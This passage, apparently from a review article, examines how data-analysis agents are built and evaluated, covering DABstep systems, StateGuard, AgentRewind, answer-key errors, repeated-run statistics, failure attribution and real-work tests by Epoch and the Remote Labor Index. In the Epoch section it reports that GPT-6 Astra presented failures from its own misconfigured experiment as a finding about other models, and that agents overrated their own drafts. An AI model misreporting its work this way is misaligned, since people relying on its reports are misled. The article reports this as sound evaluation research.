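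Data Explorer prepares much more before it receives a question. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a strong model (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) works through a batch of development questions that come with correct answers. Many of these questions share steps. For example, one question asks for a merchant's fee for a month, which requires finding the fee rules that apply, and another asks only for those rules. The model tests candidate functions against the answers to several questions and writes a more general version of any function that works for one question but fails on the next. It then puts the functions that pass into a library with a few usage examples.

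In the second phase, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, answers the test questions. It is given the functions' names and inputs but not their code, and usually has to write only a few lines that call the functions.

In the third phase, after Haiku has answered a round of questions, a strong model reviews its code and compares its solutions across similar test questions. If Haiku answered the same type of question in conflicting ways, the reviewer works out which way is right. NVIDIA then adds the reviewer's findings to Haiku's prompt for later rounds.

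DataPilot, from the database company OceanBase, also builds up a store of rules and code. In *Beyond Fine-tuning*, Gao (2026) gives the example of "domestic transactions" in a table with three country columns, for the card's issuer, the merchant's bank and the customer's internet address. The system writes three candidate definitions, tests each against what Gao calls a "Golden Answer", and stores the best one as the rule for all future questions. It also uses past crashes to write functions that handle missing values, and replaces slow code with faster versions. Gao presents the design as a way to stop the model from reasoning from scratch.

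Known answers can show an agent that it has misunderstood what a question means, which an error message can't. Suppose the shop's accountant has already worked out that March sales were £398. An agent could try three definitions of sales: all orders (£438), orders shipped or delivered (£398), and delivered orders only (£230). Only the second matches the accountant's total. But "all orders except refunds" would also give £398 in March, and would differ from the second definition only in a month with, say, a cancelled order. More solved examples make such a coincidence less likely, which may be why NVIDIA tests each function against several questions.

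### Four scores from different kinds of test

NVIDIA compares four systems on DABstep. The time for DS-STAR in the table comes from Nam and colleagues' ten development tasks.

| System | Model that answers | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Explorer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.95% | 87.5% | 20 seconds |
| DataPilot | not given | 87.57% | 86.11% | not given |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.93% | 90.2% | 10 minutes |
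| DS-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.24% | 87.5% | 3 minutes |

The scores don't support NVIDIA's conclusion that preparation allows smaller models to outperform larger ones on complex problems, because the systems were tested under very different conditions. Claude Code started from scratch on every question. Data Explorer had functions that a stronger model had already checked against known answers, and its prompt contained lessons from the test questions. The reviewer in the third phase had no answer key for those questions, but it could compare many versions of the same question, which an agent that handles each question separately can't do. DataPilot had also used known answers to choose its definitions, though Gao doesn't specify which questions those answers were for.

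Stored knowledge probably accounts for most of the gap between Claude Code and Data Explorer. Preparation should help most where questions repeat, as they do in DABstep's hard tasks but not in its easy ones. Data Explorer solved 87 more hard tasks than Claude Code and two fewer easy ones. This isn't conclusive, because all four systems do well on the easy tasks, which leaves little room for a difference. NVIDIA could have settled the question by running Haiku 4.5 without the library and Opus 4.5 with it. A third run, with the library but without the lessons from the test questions, would show how much those lessons added.

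The 20 seconds per task also exclude the time that the stronger models spent writing and reviewing. This is reasonable for a company that asks the same kinds of fee question every month, since the preparation happens only once. However, the library already contains the decomposition, so Haiku's task is closer to choosing the right function than to working out a fee calculation. A high score therefore shows that the system can reuse an analysis, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a question that needs a new one.

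DABstep scores have also risen for reasons other than preparation. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat DS-STAR by almost 22 points using a general-purpose harness, a newer model and ten minutes per task, though we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. Other simple setups have improved far less. According to Ye, credible named entries on the leaderboard since the first baselines cluster between about 20% and 26%, including Adyen's own entry with GPT-5.4 at 22.2%. Ye also argues that DABstep is hard because of its documentation rather than the size or structure of its tables. If so, a system that has already turned the manual into tested functions has removed most of the difficulty of the hard tasks.

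### StateGuard tracks which results still hold

A stored rule can also go out of date in the middle of an analysis. Suppose the shop's owner hears that March sales were £398, then decides to count orders only once they have been delivered. The total falls to £230 and the average sale is no longer £79.60, but both old figures are still in the conversation and in the notebook's variables.

StateGuard, which Liao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, adds a second model, the manager, to track such changes. For each stage of the analysis, the manager records the question, the conditions that apply, the variables and their versions, the conclusions, and the links to earlier stages. One kind of link marks an earlier assumption as no longer valid. In one of the researchers' examples, a user revised a company's cost of goods partway through a calculation of investment returns. An ordinary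 agent kept using results based on the old cost, whereas StateGuard linked the revision to the earlier stage and flagged those results for recalculation.

The manager can check whether code really ran, inspect it, or run a small test program on the data. If it finds an inconsistency, it names the affected variable and the reason, but doesn't supply a corrected answer. If that isn't enough, the harness deletes the invalid variables so the agent has to recompute them. The manager has no access to the benchmark's correct answers.

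Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to repair errors. They trained it first on 3,000 example runs, some with planted errors and repairs, and then with reinforcement learning that penalised an unnecessary repair more than a missed error. This weighting makes sense because, when most steps are right, unnecessary repairs can easily do more harm than missed errors.

| Model | DABstep hard, alone | With StateGuard | LongDS, alone | With StateGuard |
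|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.77% | 43.65% | 47.14% | 54.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.28% | 35.71% | 44.33% | 53.16% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.02% | 32.01% | 35.91% | 44.36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.66% | 30.42% | 44.53% | 54.05% |

All four models improved on both benchmarks. On LongDS, the benchmark of long sessions, they gained between 7 and 10 points. GPT-5.5's gain on DABstep amounts to 26 tasks, which is fewer than the combined number of versions of two core questions. Its score without StateGuard may also be too low. GPT-5.5 got only 59.72% of the easy tasks right in this harness, whereas the much older GPT-4.1 had reached 80.56% in early 2025, so something in the setup probably lowered GPT-5.5's score. With StateGuard it solved just one more easy task, so StateGuard didn't fix the problem.

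To find out which part of StateGuard matters, Liao and colleagues tested several versions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Setup | LongDS | DABstep hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.53% | 25.66% |
| Manager with free-form memory | 43.16% | 25.66% |
| Manager's hints without a stored record | 40.77% | 21.16% |
| StateGuard with an untrained manager | 47.50% | 25.92% |
| Complete StateGuard | 54.05% | 30.42% |

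The complete system, which records what still holds, gained 9.5 points on LongDS. This gain doesn't come simply from adding another model and more computation, since a manager that kept free-form notes didn't help, and hints without a record made results worse. About two thirds of the gain appeared only after training, and on DABstep the untrained manager added only one solved task. The record is therefore useful mainly to a model that has learned when to step in.

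A checker also can't make up for ability the agent lacks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, StateGuard raised the LongDS score from 3.46% to just 4.62%.

### Measuring how errors spread

Liao and colleagues also wanted to know whether StateGuard stops mistakes from spreading. Their measure, the dependency contamination rate, is a difference between two failure rates:

$$\text{DCR} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{an earlier result it uses is wrong}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{none is})$$

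In the earlier example of the owner's eight questions about March, the agent wrongly counted the refunded mugs in its third answer. Four later answers used that result, and all four were wrong, a rate of 100%. Of the other four answers, only the third answer itself was wrong, a rate of 25%. The DCR is therefore 75 percentage points.

On LongDS, StateGuard modestly lowered the DCR, from 55.3 to 51.3 points for GPT-5.5 and from 62.6 to 56.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An answer that relied on a wrong result was still much more likely to fail than one that didn't, so part of StateGuard's benefit probably comes from preventing first mistakes.

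A high DCR doesn't prove that earlier errors caused the later ones, since some sessions are harder than others. A low DCR can also result from poor overall accuracy. DataMind, a smaller model trained for data analysis, had a DCR of only 28 points on LongDS because it got 97.5% of the answers wrong, whether or not the earlier results were right.

### AgentRewind returns to an earlier checkpoint

StateGuard's strongest repairs delete faulty variables, whereas *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can return the whole run to an earlier point. It saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The harness then restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

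AgentRewind was tested on 82 software engineering tasks rather than on data analysis. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which the agent must satisfy together. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% when the agent could only continue from its current state to 87.8% with AgentRewind.

In one task, the agent had to build a catalogue of astronomical image files and leave six deliberately damaged files unchanged. The weaker GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on after the mistake tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't match their contents. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its other repairs, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier work,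 and completed the task. Overwriting a raw data table in an analysis would cause the same kind of problem.

Restoring only part of the earlier state worked much less well.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Context and files restored, with notes | 87.8% |
| Old context left in place | 65.9% |
| No notes from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files left as they were | 43.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

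Rewinding the agent's context but not its files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the context then described a workspace that no longer existed. Rewinding the files but keeping the old context gained only 3.7 points. In a similar experiment on LongDS, the researchers cleared the agent's variables but left the conversation, with its old code and answers, in view. AgentRewind's results suggest that clearing the conversation too might have worked better.

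Some of AgentRewind's gain could come from longer runs, since Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens. To test recovery more directly, they took 50 runs that had got stuck and restarted each from the same point, once with rewinding and once without. They told both versions to try a different approach and stopped them under the same rule. AgentRewind rescued 15 of the runs, compared with four without rewinding.

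After each submission, all these agents received a description of the first requirement they hadn't met, which most analysts' agents don't get. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks to show that a run has stalled. An agent that reports £438 for March gets no such feedback and has no reason to go back. The checkpoints also cover only files, so they probably wouldn't restore a table that exists only in a notebook's memory.

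### Ten competition entries and their shared evidence

When no outside check is available, many systems generate several answers and compare them. The organisers of KDD Cup 2026, the competition based on DataSpace, examined the code, settings and prompts of the ten highest-ranked entries to see how they did this. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings.

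All ten systems turned documents or videos into structured evidence, such as tables, before calculating. Nine limited the number of repair attempts, and seven checked the content or completeness of the evidence. Three wrote down the required output as a separate specification, which is surprisingly few given that errors in columns and row structure had caused more than half of the failures in the audit of Grok 4.5 on the same benchmark.

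Agreement between a model's repeated votes was a doubtful sign of correctness. The winning system had a model vote five times on which tables a question needed. On 33 tasks where the organisers could compare its choices with a reference list, it found an average of 89.39% of the listed tables, but in five of those tasks it missed at least one table. In two of the five, the missing table got no votes in any round. The system kept unselected tables available so the agent could return to them later.

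The second-placed system generated complete answers until four agreed, with at most ten attempts. To save time, it extracted tables from documents once and reused them for every attempt. Suppose such a system read the shop's prices from a scanned list and took the kettle's price as £45 instead of £40. Every attempt would then give March sales as £413, and four matching answers would be no better evidence than one. If extraction goes wrong in 10% of tasks and nothing later corrects it, voting cannot raise accuracy above 90%. If the system instead ran four extractions that each failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail in only one task in 10,000. But the same model is likely to misread the same document in the same way more than once, so the benefit of repeating the extraction would be smaller.

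Six of the ten systems reused evidence, which leaves more of the time limit for other work. Four of those six also recorded where the evidence came from, making it possible to trace a suspicious result to its source and recalculate only what depends on it.

The study can't show which of these designs raised a score, because the ten teams made many different choices at once. To find out, Li and colleagues propose an experiment that keeps the model, tasks and total budget the same, varies how the attempts share evidence, and plants known errors in the extracted tables. It would measure whether an agent finds the faulty table and repairs every answer that used it, and how much of the budget that takes.

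## How far the scores and the failure diagnoses can be trusted

The scores cited so far may not reflect how well agents analyze data. An agent can fail a task because the benchmark's author misread the data and wrote a wrong answer key, and it can pass another without opening the files. Explanations of failed runs may also be wrong, since most come from a person or a model reading a transcript and deciding what went wrong.

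### Errors in the answer key

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%), two widely used tests that ask a model to turn a question into a database query. An AI reviewer running on OpenAI's o3 queried the data and flagged doubtful items, and SQL experts then decided each case. The true rates could be higher, because the experts looked at unflagged questions only where they expected a similar mistake. But the count also includes ambiguous questions, where the answer key may give one of several reasonable answers.

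The most common cause in both tests was a misunderstanding of the data. In one BIRD database, for example, the key's queries about schools don't use the column that separates schools from school districts. Agents make the same kind of silent error. If a benchmark's author had forgotten the shop's refunds, the key would give March sales as £438. An agent that correctly answered £398 would then fail, while one that also forgot the refunds would pass.

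Jin and colleagues then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and tested 16 agents on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. On average, an agent gained credit on 16.4 questions and lost it on 8.0. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two questions because it had counted duplicates, as the annotators had.

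A fairer answer key explains only part of these changes, because Jin and colleagues also reworded unclear questions. After the corrections, CHESS's result changed from wrong to right on 26 questions and from right to wrong on 7. For 14 of the 26, both the question and the key had changed, so those questions may have become easier. The new ranking is also uncertain, since a score of 81% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. The new ranking is good evidence against the old one, but weaker evidence that CHESS is the best agent.

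*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a benchmark of data pipelines, where an agent loads data from several sources and builds specified tables. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-Agent harness had built 46 of 203 tables correctly (22.66%). Zanoli and colleagues examined the 81 tasks in which it had produced tables with at least one wrong column. The benchmark itself had at least one error in 82.7% of these tasks, but its errors caused only 33.0% of the 660 column mismatches, so the agent had also made many mistakes.

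After the scoring program was corrected and 30 columns with unreliable answers were removed, the same agent and model got 66 tables right (32.51%). That is a large gain, but two thirds of the tables still failed. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness had raised the score more, from 1% to 22.66%.

### Questions that models can answer without the data

Other faults make scores too high. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from three data-analysis benchmarks but withheld the files. Accuracy fell by an average of 86.8% on DAEval, but only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. On QRData, the models kept about 60% of their accuracy without the data. They may have memorised some answers, relied on general knowledge, or guessed from the options in multiple-choice questions.

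For their own collection, Nie and colleagues removed every question that at least three of five leading models could answer without the files. This filter is sensible, but it keeps questions that two of the five could answer. The share of questions that models can answer without the files also varies a lot between benchmarks. GPT-5.4, for example, could answer hardly any LongDS requests that way. Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so no single adjustment can correct scores across benchmarks.

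### What repeated runs measure

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on how testers count repeated runs. Researchers call the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all of them do pass^k. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If the agent succeeds on 70% of runs, it has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in five runs but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. The higher figure is useful if someone can recognise a right answer. The shop's owner can't, so five runs that produce £398 once and £438 four times would probably mislead her.

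These formulas fail on real benchmarks because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. The table shows three ways an agent could average 70%.

| Pattern of success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17% |
| 50% of tasks always succeed, 40% succeed half the time, 10% never do | 89% | 51% |
| 70% of tasks always succeed, 30% never do | 70% | 70% |

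Real agents' results are often closer to the lower rows. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark for analysts, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 62.5% of tasks on all five attempts. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, that result would require a 91% success rate per attempt, but no model on the benchmark averages more than 71.3%.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) shows the same pattern on operations research problems, such as scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, averaged 39.6% on the easy tasks over three runs. The formulas predict at least one success on 78% of tasks and three successes on 6%, but the actual figures were 56.3% and 21.9%. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, measures the similarity of repeated runs with an intraclass correlation. This is about 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always agree.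 It was between 0.45 and 0.69 for the four agents tested.

A stable average can hide large variation on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark, GLM-5.1's overall index had a standard deviation of less than one point over five runs. Yet the model passed only 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Agents can also reach different conclusions from identical data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged three times whether the same sample showed that investment returns were predictable. When the sample contained no real effect, all three conclusions matched in 80% of cases for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. When there was a small real effect, Qwen3-32B's rate fell to 15%, below the 25% expected from three coin flips.

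This variation may come partly from the details of each step. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that repeated a task ten times scored 0.87 for consistency in their sequence of tools but 0.69 for the inputs they gave those tools. In the shop example, an agent would filter the orders in every run but not always with the same condition.

Small differences between published scores may be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent setups on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A setup's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was reported. StateGuard's gain of 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5 on DABstep's hard tasks is within that range, so it could be due to chance if each score came from a single run.

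### How people label a failed run

To explain a failure, researchers usually read the transcript, mark the step where the run went wrong and choose a cause from a list. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025), three of the paper's authors did this for 104 failures out of 204 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They first agreed on three broad phases (planning, execution and writing the response), then reviewed the logs separately and settled their differences by discussion, ending up with 19 causes. In one example, an agent crashed because a column name contained an extra space. It tried to retrieve the whole row instead, got an empty table, and kept failing until it ran out of turns.

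Lu and colleagues don't report how often they disagreed before the discussion, so a reader can't tell how much the result depends on who did the labelling. Other papers do report this, often as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.89 for three people on 30 runs. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for the position of the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, and reports 0.64 for the faulty step and 0.72 for which of several cooperating agents was responsible.

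These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the labellers marked different things. *Who&When*, an earlier collection of labelled failures, marks the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Barke and colleagues mark the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run that both teams labelled, *Who&When* marks a problem that the system got past by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues chose a later step, where the system invented a file or path. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the earliest departure that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive step. People can therefore agree on what happened but label different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as useful information and allows more than one valid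 answer.

### How well models find the faulty step

Labelling runs by hand is slow, so many researchers leave it to a model. Barke and colleagues needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Early results from models were poor. The best method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced *Who&When*, named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, according to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

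AgentRx gives the model more evidence. It turns the tool descriptions, any written policy and the events of the run into specific checks, then applies them at each step. In one case, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx recounted them from the tool's output and recorded the discrepancy. The model then reads the list of violations along with the transcript and picks the critical step. The table shows how often GPT-5 picked the same step as the human labellers.

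| Source of the failed runs | Median length | Transcript only | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Runs from two earlier collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The checks helped most on τ-bench, the only one of the first three named sources with a written policy. The gains may be slightly too high, because Barke and colleagues tried several versions of AgentRx and the table shows the best one for each source. Accuracy was much lower on long runs, where people most need help. The model identified the right type of failure in only 46% to 66% of runs. In one run, the system wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded, but the diagnosis listed the cause as a safety block at step 51, which was a later consequence of that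 error.

A model can also score well on such a test without understanding the failure, much as models could answer many QRData questions without the files. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step would be right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. In another set, where researchers had planted the errors, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step that contained any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

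Newer models still disagree about why a run failed. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named a root cause for the same 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. People decided the remaining 384.

### Judging each step of an analysis

A model that reads only the transcript is unlikely to detect a silent error, because the transcript may look normal. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The code ran and saved the image, but the zone was missing. Existing judges, which score each step from the text alone, marked the step correct. They also gave low scores to harmless mistakes, such as guessing a wrong column name and finding the right one in the error message.

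Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, DataPRM, to judge each step of an agent's analysis. DataPRM checks the step by running its own code on the data, and it can also query documents and images. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can still fix, and 0 for an error that ruins the analysis. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the more than 7,000 training examples. Its labels matched human judgement in 86 of 100 spot checks, so DataPRM was probably trained on some wrong labels.

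In a test of DataPRM, Qwen3-235B wrote several solutions to each DABstep question, and DataPRM's scores were used to choose one. The table converts the reported percentages into the number of hard tasks solved, out of 378.

| Method of choosing | From 4 solutions | From 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Maths judge with 72 billion parameters, reading only | 83 | 77 |
| Majority vote | 102 | 116 |
| DataPRM without code or the 0.5 score | 98 | 121 |
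| DataPRM with code but without the 0.5 score | 111 | 124 |
| Complete DataPRM | 113 | 128 |

DataPRM did much better than the maths judge, which got worse when it had more solutions to choose from. But DataPRM beat a majority vote by only 11 or 12 tasks, fewer than the average number of versions of one core DABstep question. Running code added 13 tasks when there were four solutions to choose from, but only three tasks when there were sixteen. These results support the idea that a judge should inspect the data, but they don't show how many silent errors DataPRM caught, since they only measure which finished answer it preferred.

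*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that checks the agent's files as well as its steps. In one example, an agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands, but a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and no error appeared in the transcript. The supervising model found that the predictions were all identical and traced the problem to the path. Across 38 mostly tabular Kaggle competitions, supervision raised the agent's average leaderboard percentile from 60.8 to 69.0, counting the best of five attempts at each. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-Next and the supervisor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice.

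### Testing a diagnosis by changing the run

Even a label everyone agrees on doesn't prove what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that readers of a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite an earlier study in which verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. The failure counts for DataSpace and LongDS and the observations about DABstep all come from reading transcripts, so they share this weakness.

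Suppose a reader concludes that the shop's agent reported £438 because it never opened the note of definitions. To test this, a researcher could restore the run to the point just before the filter, make the agent open the note, and let it continue, repeating this five times. The researcher would also need five runs from the same point without this change, because the agent might have recovered anyway. If the agent reaches £398 four times with the note and once without, the diagnosis has good support. If it reads the note and still counts the refunds, the unopened note wasn't enough to explain the failure.

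*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies this test to 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. A model reads the failed run, picks one step and supplies a replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. The replacement's score is the success rate after it minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action at that step. Subtracting this baseline matters because agents that simply restarted from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. By contrast, *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If every attempt had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, three useless replacements would produce at least one success 62% of the time.

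Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. In one case, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and the run then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five without the change. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order, which raised successes from none to three. A benchmark that labels only one step as the error would have marked one of these repairs wrong.

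A repair can succeed without fixing the original cause, because a good last step can make up for an earlier mistake. A successful repair also doesn't show whether seeing earlier errors made the agent perform worse, an effect called self-conditioning. To test for this effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend keeping the files and variables fixed, changing only the history that the agent sees, and comparing the continuations. If the mistake damaged a table, the researcher has to repair the table too, or the corrected history will describe data that doesn't exist.

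A snapshot of a run can leave out information needed to restore it exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% did. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores had been identical throughout, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the problem.

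## Agents on real work

Real work rarely comes with an answer key, so someone has to judge whether an agent's result is good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has done this with its staff's work tasks. The Remote Labor Index does the same with projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Agents score poorly on both, yet some people who use the same models describe them as fully capable.

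### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch ran a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would get, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

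In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. But Epoch would have rejected every result or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a November round with six models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. But if the November round was about as small as October's, a few results could account for much of the gap.

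A model can meet 82% of the requirements on average and still finish no tasks. Probabilities compound across requirements just as they do across steps, so a model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet them all on only 14% of tasks. Real requirements also differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may be meeting mostly the easier ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

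Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also too few to rule out occasional success. A model that could finish 24% of such tasks would fail all 11 about one time in twenty. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the remaining ones even as they improve.

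It is useful to compare models with contractors as well as employees. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. An organisation that already pays contractors for such analysis and checks their work could use a model in the same way.

### First drafts and missed findings

Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This fits METR's finding that agents in failed software runs struggled most when feedback was unclear. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

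That last fault is a serious problem for iterative refinement, because an agent that rates its weak draft as good has no reason to revise it. If the harness forces a revision, the agent may polish the wording and leave the main problem alone. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models working on maths problems also rarely changed their first answer after reflecting on it. Reports for Epoch's tasks are harder to revise than maths answers in one respect, because a report can meet every formal requirement and still leave out what matters most.

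In October, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind while running a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities instead of a flaw in its own setup. This is like an agent that fails to find a price for a fifth of the shop's orders and reports that those orders brought in no money. The count may be correct, but the agent skipped the step of checking why so many results were empty. Looking at a few of the empty runs might have revealed the cause.

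Running more experiments doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a new method of training AI models and try to match the improvement from a recent human-written paper that their models had never seen. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and, unlike the shop's agent, could measure whether an idea had worked. Their best efforts still achieved just 15% of the paper's improvement. However, the test uses only one paper for comparison so far, and matching a published research advance is much harder than anything most analysts have to do.

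### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of work. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so a reasonable client would accept it.

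The table shows the best score at launch in October 2025 and the four highest since. The number of projects is calculated from the percentages.

| Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| Manus, best at launch | 2.50% | 6 |

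The top three scores date from July 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Fable 5's score was initially 16.1%, because US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, which could easily be chance.

Some of the rise since launch may come from a better harness. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. They also ran in Claude Code or Codex on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. Running one of the 2025 models in this setup would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

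The new setup also adds iterative refinement, in which a second agent, the critic, opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for revision until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because it had found, much as Epoch did, that agents were too optimistic about their own work. It reports that the critic improved results, but doesn't give scores for the setup without it.

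Automated evaluation is still a poor substitute for a client's judgment. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the 3.3% of projects that human evaluators had accepted from four earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human evaluators' rates for the same models. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture made with an image generator. An evaluator has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

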